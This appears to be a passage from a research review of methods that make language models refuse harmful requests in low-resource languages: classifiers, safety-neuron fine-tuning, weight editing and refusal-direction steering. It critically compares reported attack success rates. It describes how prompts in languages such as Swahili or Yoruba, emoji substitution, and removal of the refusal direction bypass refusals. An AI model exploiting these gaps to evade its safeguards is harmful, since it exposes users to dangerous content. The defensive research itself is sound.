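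A soft prompt is easy to remove and leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it affects ordinary answers while in use. On AlpacaEval, which tests general English instructions by comparing answers with GPT-4-Turbo's, Mistral scored 29.6 with no safety prompt and 25.2 with MCD. Li and colleagues warn that a safety prompt alone does not stop other kinds of jailbreak, and that MCD may be hard to apply to models that already have strong safeguards, or may even harm them. Their example of such a model is Qwen2.5-14B. Without any safety prompt, it complied with at most 4% of the prompts in English, Danish, Korean and Greek, but with 59% of the AdvBench prompts in Irish. Adding the ordinary safety prompt raised the Irish figure to 64%.

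## Training only the layers, neurons or pathways that languages share

Fine-tuning the whole model to refuse in more languages can damage abilities unrelated to safety. Several methods from 2026 therefore first locate the parts of a model that handle harmful requests in more than one language, then design the training around those parts. If the model uses the same parts for other languages, training in a few languages should also make it safer in the rest.

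### A harm classifier at the semantic bottleneck

LASA, the method of Yang and colleagues, begins by finding the semantic bottleneck, where hidden states group mainly by meaning. In the second stage, they freeze the model and train the harm classifier described earlier on that layer's hidden states. The classifier turns a prompt's hidden state $h$ into a number $z = f_\phi(h)$, and $\sigma(z)$ is its estimate of the probability that the prompt is harmful. Training minimizes

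$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[s\log\sigma(z) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(z))\big]$$

where $s$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. If the classifier gives a harmful prompt a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it gives 0.2, the loss is 1.61.

The third stage trains the model to use the classifier's output. When the classifier flags a prompt, the system adds a short text before the answer, stating that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language. Otherwise the model answers as usual. The paper's formula gives the model the number $z$ instead, but according to the appendix, the implementation uses text. Yang and colleagues train the model with KTO on good and bad answers that follow this text. The classifier keeps running after training, so LASA is partly a filter inside the model, and running the model without the classifier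 removes some of the protection.

The training data covered only English, Chinese and Korean. The table shows attack success rates in percent for two held-out languages, on MultiJail and on a translated version of HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts. The "best alternative" is whichever of six other methods, trained on the same three languages, had the lowest rate:

| Model | Test set | Language | Untrained | Best alternative | LASA |
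|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MultiJail | Swahili | 56 | 44 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MultiJail | Bengali | 27 | 11 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | Swahili | 86 | 56 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | Bengali | 52 | 14 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MultiJail | Swahili | 46 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MultiJail | Bengali | 39 | 9 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | Swahili | 58 | 23 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | Bengali | 65 | 15 | 17 |

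The largest difference is for Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili, where LASA cut the rate on MultiJail from 56% to 13%, while the other methods, including MPO, left it between 44% and 57%. Nearly all the published rates are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 prompts per language. With so few prompts, LASA's true rate could be from about 8% to 21%, still far below 44%. In Bengali, LASA's lead is much smaller, and on HarmBench the preference method ORPO did slightly better with both models.

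Some of Qwen's Swahili refusals are barely readable. One of the paper's examples translates as "Sorry, I don't know what to ask for before". The judge had no "invalid" option, so a harmless answer like this counts as a success, even though a Swahili speaker would learn nothing from it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate across both test sets was 2.8% with the classifier at the bottleneck and 8.0% with it at the last layer. KTO without any classifier reached 4.4%. The choice of training method in the third stage matters less on average than the classifier's position, but the differences are larger in Swahili, where Qwen's rate was 15.5% with supervised fine-tuning, 19% with KTO and 28.5% with ORPO.

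Yang and colleagues did not test the classifier and the added text on an untrained model, so it is unclear how much the third stage contributes. A developer with a reliable classifier could skip that stage and return a fixed refusal written by a fluent speaker.

The LASA paper also doesn't report how often the classifier flags harmless prompts, and it tests only requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Borderline requests are harder to classify, especially in low-resource languages. Before using LASA, developers should measure its false alarm rate in each target language.

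The classifier can also miss harmful meaning that the model's middle layers do not yet represent. Yang and colleagues tested this with prompts that replace words with emoji. When the emoji closely matched the original words, LASA lowered the attack success rate from 29% to 3%. When the meaning had to be inferred, LASA lowered the rate only from 33% to 11%, while ORPO reached 4%.

### Updating only the English safety neurons

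LASA still trains the whole model in its third stage, but Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, update only about half a percent of the weights. They look for individual neurons in the attention components, which move information between tokens.

Their material is a set of 802 English jailbreak prompts with safe refusals, plus 1,000 ordinary questions with normal answers, all translated into the other languages. They score each neuron $N$ by how far the model's output vector $f(x)$ moves without it, averaged over a set of prompts $\mathcal{D}$:

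$$I(N,\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\,\big\|f(x) - f_{-N}(x)\big\|$$

For each language $t$, they list the top-scoring 3% of neurons in each layer on the harmful prompts, $\mathcal{S}_t^{\text{harm}}$, and remove any that are also in the top 3% on the ordinary questions, $\mathcal{S}_t^{\text{norm}}$. More than 90% of the neurons on one list are also on the other, presumably because they handle things like grammar and vocabulary. The few that remain are the language's safety neurons, and a language shares the ones that are also English safety neurons:

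$$\text{MS}_t = \mathcal{S}_t^{\text{harm}} \setminus \mathcal{S}_t^{\text{norm}}, \qquad \text{SS}_t = \text{MS}_t \cap \text{MS}_{\text{en}}$$

Suppose the English safety neurons are numbers 3, 8, 15 and 21, and the Thai ones are 8, 21 and 40, so the two languages share 8 and 21. Training updates all four English neurons but not 40, in the hope that harmful Thai prompts will start to activate 3 and 15 as well. The English set by definition includes every safety neuron that another language shares with English, so training updates those too.

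The training itself is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the 802 prompts and refusals, in English and in translation, with a mask that blocks every other update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(M \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $M$ is 1 for weights that belong to English safety neurons and 0 for the rest.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the data and the neurons separately. The table gives average attack success rates on MultiJail in percent, over English and six other languages:

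| Model | Untrained | Safety neurons, English data only | Random neurons, all languages | Safety neurons, all languages | All weights, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9 | 23.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.9 | 21.7 | 19.5 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5 | 11.0 | 13.1 | 2.2 | 3.8 |

Choosing the right neurons helped in all three models, but it wasn't enough without data in other languages. With English data alone, Gemma became less safe than before training, and Qwen3 hardly changed. Training random neurons on all the languages more than halved the rate for Gemma and Llama, so some of the method's success comes from the translated refusals.

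The clearest benefit of updating so few weights is that the model keeps its general ability. Training all of Gemma's weights cut its accuracy on multilingual MMLU from 79% to 13%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form. Updating only the safety neurons left accuracy at 79%. A lighter form of full training might have done less damage. The paper also compares its method with LoRA, a common technique that trains small added matrices, but it reports identical safety results for Gemma and Llama, so one set is probably a copying error.

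Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 several times, leaving out a different language each time to test how well safety transferred to it. When they left out Bengali, the attack success rate in Bengali still fell from 66% to 13% on one test set and from 73% to 15% on the other. (The paper's tables are inconsistent about which starting rate belongs to which set, but the reduction is large either way.) When they left out Nepali, the other language with very little text, the rate in Nepali fell from 27% to 7% and from 56% to 14%.

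### From separate neurons to pathways

*Who Bridges Safety?* extends this work from individual neurons to the connections between them. It uses a similar subtraction to find each language's safety neurons in the feed-forward components, which process each token separately after attention. It then keeps only the neurons that link neighbouring layers.

There are two kinds of link. In the first, two neurons tend to be active on the same harmful prompts. The phi coefficient measures this:

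$$\varphi_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of prompts on which each neuron is active, and $p_{ij}$ is the share on which both are. Suppose each neuron is active on 20% of harmful prompts. If they were independent, both would be active on 4%. If the actual figure is 12%, $\varphi$ is 0.5. If the figure on harmless prompts is 6%, $\varphi$ there is 0.125, so the link is mostly specific to harmful prompts.

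The paper defines the threshold inconsistently, which matters for anyone reproducing the method. The main text requires the *difference* between the two coefficients to be at least 1.5, which almost no pair of neurons could reach, since each coefficient lies between −1 and 1. An appendix describes the same threshold as a ratio, which makes more sense. The pair in the example has a ratio of 4, so it would pass.

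The second kind of link is directional, meaning that a change in the first neuron's activity noticeably changes the second's. A language's safety pathways consist of both kinds of link. As before, training on translated prompts and refusals updates only the English pathways, changing 0.5 to 0.7% of the weights.

The paper also has a useful explanation of when this kind of training should transfer. Suppose the training loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{en}} + \alpha\mathcal{L}_t$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the target-language data. For a small update, the target-language loss changes by approximately

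$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_t \approx -\eta\Big(\nabla\mathcal{L}_t\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{en}} + \alpha\,\big\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_t\big\|^2\Big)$$

with both gradients taken over the shared weights only. The first term is positive when English and the target language "want" to change those weights in similar directions. The second is never negative.

Suppose two languages share two weights, and the loss gradient on those weights is (3, 0) for English and (1, 2) for the target language. Training on English alone lowers the target-language loss by 3η. But if the target-language gradient is (−1, 2), the same training raises that loss by 3η. Adding target-language data with $\alpha = 1$ changes this to a decrease of 2η. English training can therefore fail to help another language even when the two share many weights. This could explain why English data made Gemma less safe in Zhang and colleagues'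 experiment.

Training pathways on English data alone had the opposite effect on the same model, lowering Gemma's average on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9%. Adding the other languages lowered it to 2.3%. The two studies used different components, languages and training settings, so the reason for their disagreement is unclear. In Qwen3-8B, English data alone left the average at 23.4%, while using all the languages brought it to 8.3%.

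Whether the links themselves matter is less clear. Updating all of Gemma's safety neurons, linked or not, gave 2.9%, close to the 2.3% for pathways. The difference was much larger in Qwen3, at 23.7% and 8.3%, but that result is odd. Training only the 4,773 neurons with the first kind of link gave 23.5%, and adding 265 more lowered the rate to 8.3%. Yet training all 7,050 safety neurons, which include all of these, gave 23.7%. Repeated runs would show whether the 265 neurons are that important.

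Here too, safety improved in languages left out of training. When five languages were left out one at a time, Gemma's average rate on MultiJail in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%.

Unlike most of the studies so far, this one also tested the models on harmless requests that sound dangerous, using the XSTest benchmark. Refusals fell from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama-3.1 and from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3. XSTest was written in English, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the models needlessly refuse requests in Bengali or Swahili.

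### Baselines from an experiment with less data

*Who Bridges Safety?* reports that training on pathways beats every method it was compared with. On MultiJail, Llama-3.1 averaged 4.6% over five languages with this method, compared with 6.2% for MPO and 17.1% for DPO. But the paper's results for MPO, DPO, eight other methods and the untrained models match those of Zhao and colleagues to the second decimal place, in every language and on both test sets. Newly trained models would almost never agree so closely, so the comparison figures almost certainly come from the earlier experiment.

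Every method in that experiment trained on 100 prompts per language, while the pathway method had 802. Zhao and colleagues found diminishing returns from more data, so the extra prompts may not explain much. Still, nobody has trained MPO and the pathway method on the same examples.

Differences in measurement may matter more. Untrained Gemma has attack success rates of 20.3% in Bengali and 14.6% in Korean in the main comparison, but 13.0% and 10.2% on the same benchmark in the paper's own test of held-out languages. If the newer measurements are more lenient, every method whose results were copied from the older experiment looks worse than it should. One possible reason for the difference is that Zhao and colleagues counted unrelated answers as successful attacks.

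Zhang and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness. Their MultiJail results for MPO and DPO also match those in Zhao and colleagues' earlier paper, but they report 66% for untrained Llama-3.1 in Bengali, compared with 50% in the earlier paper.

In comparing pathways with neurons, *Who Bridges Safety?* repeats most of Zhang and colleagues' published results for the neuron method, but it gives Llama's rate in Bengali on MultiJail as 10.03% instead of the original 6.03%, without explaining the change. With the original figure, Llama's average over English, Chinese, Korean and Bengali is 3.4% for neurons and 4.3% for pathways, so pathways did slightly worse. For Gemma, pathways did slightly better, at 2.1% against 2.8%.

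Gaps this small are also within the judges' margin of error. GPT-4o, which scored the answers in both studies, agreed with a second judge model on 97% of English answers but only 65% of Swahili ones. The comparisons with random neurons and full training are more reliable evidence for both methods, because each study ran them itself.

### Do more shared neurons make a language safer?

Both studies report that, before training, models are safer in languages with more shared neurons or pathways. They also report that disabling the shared parts weakens refusals across languages far more than disabling random parts does. This is good evidence that refusals depend on the shared parts, but it does not show that having few of them is what makes a model unsafe in a language.

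The simplest alternative is that a language's safety and the number of neurons it shares with English both depend on how well the model knows the language. A language with little pretraining text may score low on both without one causing the other. Noise could also produce this pattern. If a model barely understands Nepali prompts, its neurons' scores on them will be erratic, and chance alone will reduce how many match the English list. With only six to nine languages besides English, neither study can separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues give no correlation coefficient because they say the relationship isn't linear.

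Zhang and colleagues report that safer languages have more safety neurons in total, but their published overlaps suggest the opposite. If both lists for a language contain 3% of the neurons, as the paper describes, a smaller overlap between the lists leaves more safety neurons. The average overlap was 94.7% in English and 91.0% in Bengali, which leaves 5.3% of the English list and 9.0% of the Bengali one. Bengali should therefore have about 1.7 times as many safety neurons as English. The lists may differ in size in practice, but the paper doesn't say so.

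Both studies also found more shared neurons or pathways after training, when the models were safer. The training pushed exactly those neurons to respond to translated harmful prompts, so an increase was likely whether or not sharing more neurons made the models safer. A better test would compare models trained on the same amount of text in each of two languages but with different numbers of neurons shared between them.

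For now, the number of shared neurons is best treated as a rough sign of how well a model knows a language. A developer would predict transfer better by checking whether the English and target-language gradients agree, since transfer depends on that agreement in the formula above.

### Editing the weights without training

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) replace training with a single calculation. They find safety neurons in the feed-forward components by comparing activity on harmful and harmless prompts. Low-resource languages share fewer of these neurons with English, so they argue that strengthening the English neurons won't be enough for those languages. Instead, they change the weights leading into the safety neurons so that a harmful prompt in a language such as Bengali activates them much as its English version does.

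Let $X_t$ hold the inputs that harmful target-language prompts send to a layer, one prompt per row. $W$ holds the weights from those inputs to the layer's safety neurons, and $Y_{\text{en}}$ the activity that the English prompts produce in the same neurons. The gap to close is $D = Y_{\text{en}} - X_t W$. The method looks for the change in weights $\Delta$ that minimizes

$$\big\|X_t\Delta - D\big\|^2 + \gamma\,\big\|X_{\text{safe}}\Delta\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\big\|\Delta\big\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \text{rank}(\Delta)\le r$$

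The first term closes the gap, the second penalizes any effect on harmless prompts, whose inputs are $X_{\text{safe}}$, and the third keeps the change small. The rank limit restricts the edit to a few directions so that it doesn't fit quirks of the sample. For simplicity, the calculation ignores the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input.

Without the rank limit, this is a standard least-squares problem with the solution

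$$M = Q^{-1}X_t^{\top}D, \qquad Q = X_t^{\top}X_t + \gamma X_{\text{safe}}^{\top}X_{\text{safe}} + \lambda I$$

The method limits the rank to $r$ by factoring $Q$ into $R^{\top}R$, keeping only the $r$ largest singular values of $RM$, and multiplying the result by $R^{-1}$.

Suppose a safety neuron has two inputs. The harmful Bengali prompt gives it inputs (2, 1), and its activity is 2 below the English level. A harmless prompt gives it inputs (0, 1). With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the solution is $\Delta = (0.73, 0.18)$. This raises the neuron's activity by 1.64 on the harmful prompt, closing most of the gap, and by only 0.18 on the harmless one. Most of the change is to the first input's weight because the harmless prompt doesn't use that input.

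The method needs only translated harmful and harmless prompts, not gradients or answers in any language. The rank needs little tuning, since Llama-3.2-1B's attack success rate stayed between 15% and 18% for every rank from 4 to 512. The harmless prompts are essential, however, because leaving them out cut the model's accuracy in grade-school mathematics from 18% to 11%. Liang and colleagues don't report how long the calculation takes.

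Liang and colleagues tested seven models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 313 harmful prompts in eight languages. They also applied the edit to models already trained with MPO. These are the shares of unsafe answers for three of the models, in percent:

| Model | Language | Untrained | Edit | MPO | MPO and edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Average of eight | 28.3 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
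| Llama-3.2-1B | Bengali | 57.2 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Average of eight | 11.7 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Bengali | 35.1 | 20.8 | 29.1 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average of eight | 11.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bengali | 31.3 | 19.2 | 8.0 | 3.5 |

The edit did better than MPO on both Llama models but worse on all five Qwen models. Combining them gave the fewest unsafe answers on average for every model, so the edit is probably most useful as a lightweight addition to other training. On its own, it leaves many unsafe answers in Bengali, where improvement was most needed. It also slightly increased unsafe answers in Hebrew, from 109 to 115 out of 313 in the smaller Llama model and from 39 to 46 in the larger. The judge, Qwen3Guard, only flagged unsafe content, so nonsense could count as safe.

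Liang and colleagues use "zero-shot" to mean that the test prompts were new. The edit was calculated from translated prompts in the same eight languages as the test, so the results don't show whether it helps other languages.

### Which methods need answers in the target language

Updating safety neurons or pathways normally requires 802 translated refusals in each target language, so a developer still depends on the quality of machine translation or pays people to check it. The tests that left one language out of training suggest that a developer doesn't need data in a new language if the training covers enough others.

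Sparse weight editing needs prompts in the target language but no answers. LASA trains its classifier and model without prompts or answers in the target language, though it does need answers in the languages it trains on. It is therefore the better candidate for a language where even translated prompts are unreliable, provided the model understands the language well enough for the classifier to work. Developers would still need some trustworthy prompts in that language to test whether the classifier works.

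## Steering with a refusal direction found in English

Steering adds a vector to a model's hidden states each time the model runs, instead of changing the weights once before deployment, as sparse weight editing does. For safety, that vector is usually the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. If the direction works the same way in every language, developers could compute it from a few hundred English prompts and use it to strengthen refusals in Swahili without any training or Swahili data.

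### Computing the direction and adding it

Let $h(x)$ be the hidden state for prompt $x$ at a chosen layer, near the end of the prompt. With a set of harmful prompts $\mathcal{D}_H$ and a set of harmless ones $\mathcal{D}_N$, the direction and the steering step are

$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_H|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_N|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_N} h(x), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, r$$

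The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Take an invented model whose hidden states have two coordinates. The second coordinate marks the language, and the model refuses whenever the first is above 3. In English, harmful prompts average (4, 2) and harmless ones (0, 2), so $r$ = (4, 0). In Swahili, the averages are (2.5, 6) and (0.5, 6). The Swahili direction would be (2, 0), which is parallel to the English one but half as long. The table shows what happens to a typical prompt of each kind when the English direction is added:

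| Prompt | No steering | $\alpha$ = 0.5 | $\alpha$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (4, 2), refuses | (6, 2), refuses | (8, 2), refuses |
| English, harmless | (0, 2), answers | (2, 2), answers | (4, 2), refuses |
| Swahili, harmful | (2.5, 6), answers | (4.5, 6), refuses | (6.5, 6), refuses |
| Swahili, harmless | (0.5, 6), answers | (2.5, 6), answers | (4.5, 6), refuses |

At half strength, steering fixes the Swahili failure without making the model refuse harmless prompts. At full strength, the model refuses everything. Steering moves every prompt by the same amount, so it changes where harmful and harmless prompts sit relative to the point at which the model refuses, but not how far apart they are. In Swahili, any strength between about 0.13 and 0.62 works, and the range would be narrower if the two kinds of prompt were closer together.

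### One direction in 14 languages

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction largely controls refusal in English. Wang and colleagues tested whether it does so in other languages. They translated English prompts into 13 languages with Google Translate and named the dataset PolyRefuse. For each language, they computed a direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, leaving out harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse.

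The refusal directions from different languages were roughly parallel. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were most similar around layer 12 of 32, close to the model's semantic bottleneck. Adding the English direction cut Gemma-2-9B's compliance with harmful prompts to 0% in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where Gemma still complied with 28% of the prompts, about half as many as before. Directions from German and Thai worked about as well as the English one. In a separate test, removing a direction found in English, German, Chinese or Thai weakened refusals across the other languages, so the models rely on these directions to refuse.

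However, treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark and study of multilingual safety, reports that later research found that refusal involves several dimensions and that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A model can therefore detect that a request is harmful without refusing it.

### Does the model miss the harm or fail to act on it?

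If the direction is shared, the gap between languages needs another explanation. Wang and colleagues argue that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, this time grouping hidden states by harmfulness, so a higher score means cleaner separation. The table sets their scores beside the share of harmful prompts with which each model complied:

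| Language | Llama-3.1-8B complied | Separation | Qwen2.5-7B complied | Separation | Gemma-2-9B complied | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.24 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 14.9% | 0.20 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 0.21 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 74.0% | 0.29 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

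English has the best separation in all three models, as the explanation predicts. But in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba comes second, although both models comply with most harmful Yoruba prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Yoruba prompts forming tight clusters, which raises the score even if the clusters are close together. They may be right, but then the score is a poor guide to safety in the language where the gap is largest.

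Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, offer a different explanation. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested the same three models. On average, the models refused 88% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 44% in low-resource ones. Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from ten high-resource languages together and scored each prompt by how far its hidden state lies along it:

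$$s(x) = h(x)\cdot v, \qquad v = \frac{r}{\|r\|}$$

They then calculated the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one in the same language. This was above 0.85 for most languages, including some in which the model seldom refused. But the scores of harmful prompts had shifted downwards, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses. Likewise, a threshold of 1.5 on the first coordinate would perfectly separate the harmful and harmless prompts in the invented Swahili example above, but the model's threshold is 3.

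This is good evidence that the models often detect harm in languages where they don't refuse. It is weaker evidence about difficult cases, because the harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are ordinary instructions that differ from the harmful ones in subject and wording. Wang and colleagues' explanation may still be correct for low-resource languages when harmful and harmless prompts closely resemble each other, as in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*.

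### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in the original PolyRefuse with very little text and few language tools. Ivanova's *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* adds three more and repeats the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B. These are the compliance rates before and after adding the English direction, with the separation between harmful and harmless prompts:

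| Language | Complied before | Complied after | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | not reported | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.07 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.05 |

Steering almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian and roughly halved it in the other two languages. Here separation follows safety fairly closely, including in Yoruba, which scored 0.09. Yoruba scored 0.29 in Wang and colleagues' results for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, so these scores are more useful for comparing languages within one model than across models. Belarusian probably benefits from its closeness to Russian, which has far more text.

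Only the Belarusian direction was parallel to the English one. At layer 30, where Ivanova steered the model, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English direction. Adding the English direction still halved compliance in Bashkir, presumably because the added vector affects later layers whatever the language of the prompt. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik had no reliable effect in any language, so the direction has to come from a language in which the model already refuses fairly well.

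The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one in layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction in layers 20 to 25. Steering might therefore work better at a different layer for each language, but Ivanova did not test this. The results come from one model and machine-translated prompts. Ivanova checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Persian, and is least confident about the Bashkir ones.

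The drop in compliance doesn't show that steering is a usable defence in these languages. If the model barely separates harmful from harmless Bashkir prompts, steering strong enough to stop half the harmful answers may also stop many harmless ones. Ivanova doesn't report how often the steered model refused harmless requests.

### Steering can change the language of the answer

Upadhyaya and Sikdar found another possible drawback. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature adds its own direction to the hidden state, so researchers can calculate how similar the directions for safety are to those that mark a particular language. If the two are similar, changing one is likely to change the other.

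To test this, they altered a few safety features while the models wrote the first 100 tokens of their answers. In Hindi, they suppressed the five features most associated with harmful answers, and all three models gave fewer harmful answers. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the similarity between these features and the Hindi features was above 0.5, much of the output was no longer in Hindi, and fewer than 80% of the answers were fully fluent. In Gemma-2-9B, where the similarity was 0.04, the answers stayed in Hindi and 95% were fully fluent.

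A second experiment replaced Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones. The table shows how similar the two sets were and how far the share of Vietnamese in the answers fell:

| Model | Similarity of Vietnamese and Chinese features | Fall in share of Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.4 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.22 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | 61 points |

The change made the models only slightly safer, by 2 to 6 percentage points. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar chose safety features orthogonal to the language features, the answers stayed in Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by a relative 12% instead of 20%.

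Three models and a few experiments are not enough to establish a general rule, and none of the eight languages has as little text as Swahili. But at least in Llama and Gemma, the results support steering at a middle layer, where languages share the most safety features. In the late layers, English was the language whose features had the least in common with the others'. Choosing the layer well can also limit side effects. Strengthening the features associated with safe answers at layer 18 of Llama lowered harmful answers in German by 12 points, while the share of German in the output fell by 6 points.

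### Testing steering as a defence

Steering had almost no effect on safety when Qin and colleagues included it among the methods they compared with self-distillation. The average attack success rate on MultiJail rose from 21.7% to 23.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 21.2% to 22.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 20.3% to 20.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. It fell from 22.0% to 21.5% for Llama-2-7B. Wang and colleagues didn't evaluate steering as a defence.

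These figures are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' results, in which adding the direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages, including for Qwen2.5-7B. Qin and colleagues say they followed the original settings but don't give the layer, the strength or the language from which they took the direction. The steering did change the models, since Llama-3's accuracy on MMMLU fell from 48% to 44%, and from 31% to 18% in Yoruba. A badly chosen layer or too little strength could explain why refusals hardly changed.

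The scoring also puts steering at a disadvantage, because it counts invalid responses as successful attacks, and steering a model towards refusal won't improve its ability to write Swahili. That can't explain the lack of improvement in Italian or Korean, however. Qin and colleagues' comparison shows that steering can fail with standard settings, but it provides little evidence about how well a carefully tuned version would work.

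Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, did tune the strength and also measured refusals of harmless prompts. The method sets a floor on how far each hidden state lies along the English direction:

$$h' = h + \max\big(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot v\big)\,v$$

The floor $\alpha$ raises any prompt below it to $\alpha$ and leaves the others unchanged. In the earlier example, a floor of 3.5 would move both Swahili prompts to 3.5 on the first coordinate. This would remove the difference between them, so the model would refuse both.

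Something close to this happened in Llama-3-8B, which refused at least 96% of harmless prompts in all six languages tested. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were more mixed. The table gives the share of prompts refused at the highest strength, based on 90 to 100 harmful and 50 harmless prompts per language:

| Language | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igala | 2% | 51% | 6% |
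| Igbo | 22% | 60% | 10% |
| Yoruba | 1% | 36% | 24% |
| Hausa | 4% | 55% | 50% |
| Swahili | 2% | 13% | 12% |
| Arabic | 11% | 1% | 0% |

Steering worked best in Igala, a Nigerian language. In Hausa and Swahili, the steered model refused harmless prompts almost as often as harmful ones. The paper's abstract says this model refused fewer than 8% of harmless prompts, but this is true of only two of these languages.

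Even the better results need caution, because most of the refusals from the 7B and 8B models were statements that the model was unsure of the language. In Arabic, steering made Qwen less safe, and Faruna concludes that the English direction doesn't fit Arabic in any model. But Wang and colleagues found that the same Qwen model complied with only 16% of harmful Arabic prompts before steering, whereas Faruna's figures imply 89%. The two studies must have used very different prompts or ways of identifying refusals, and Faruna doesn't explain how the refusals were flagged.

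One way to limit side effects is to change a smaller part of the model. *Soteria* (2025) selects the attention heads that matter most in each language and adjusts their parameters. It reports fewer unsafe answers in both high- and low-resource languages. Because it edits weights, the method is closer to the neuron methods than to adding a vector while the model runs, although the paper's subtitle calls it steering.

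### Steering only the prompts that look harmful

To avoid needless refusals, Aziz and colleagues decide for each prompt whether to steer. They train a classifier on hidden states from ten high-resource languages. The classifier uses ten directions instead of one because the languages' directions are similar but not identical. They then adjust the classifier and its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.

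If the classifier flags a prompt, the system adds the shared direction at one middle layer. The amount comes from the scores of high-resource prompts:

$$\lambda = Q_{0.75}(s_H) - Q_{0.25}(s_N)$$

Here $Q_{0.75}(s_H)$ is the score that three quarters of the harmful prompts fall below, and $Q_{0.25}(s_N)$ is the score that a quarter of the harmless ones fall below. If these scores are 5 and −1, the system adds 6 units of the direction. Because the strength is calculated from the scores, developers don't have to search for the right value in each language. If the classifier doesn't flag the prompt, the system suppresses the direction to prevent a needless refusal.

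The table shows the average share of harmful and harmless prompts refused in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, with the harmful share first:

| Model | No steering | Classifier without target-language examples | Classifier with 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% / 13.5% | 55.1% / 16.4% | 62.7% / 20.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3% / 10.1% | 84.3% / 8.7% | 90.8% / 11.3% |
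| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% / 5.9% | 24.3% / 5.2% | 48.0% / 6.5% |

With the 64 examples, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 44% to 67% on average across the three models, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 10% to 13%. Two earlier steering methods did worse with the same data. CAST, which also steers only when a prompt meets a condition, refused 52% of harmful prompts and 18% of harmless ones. AdaSteer, which varies the steering strength from prompt to prompt, refused 60% of harmful prompts and 53% of harmless ones.

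Some languages had poor results that the averages don't show. Qwen refused 87% of harmful Yoruba prompts after steering, but also 49% of harmless ones, up from 40%. In Amharic, it still refused only 32% of harmful prompts. The harmless test prompts were again ordinary instructions, so steering probably increases refusals more for harmless requests that sound dangerous.

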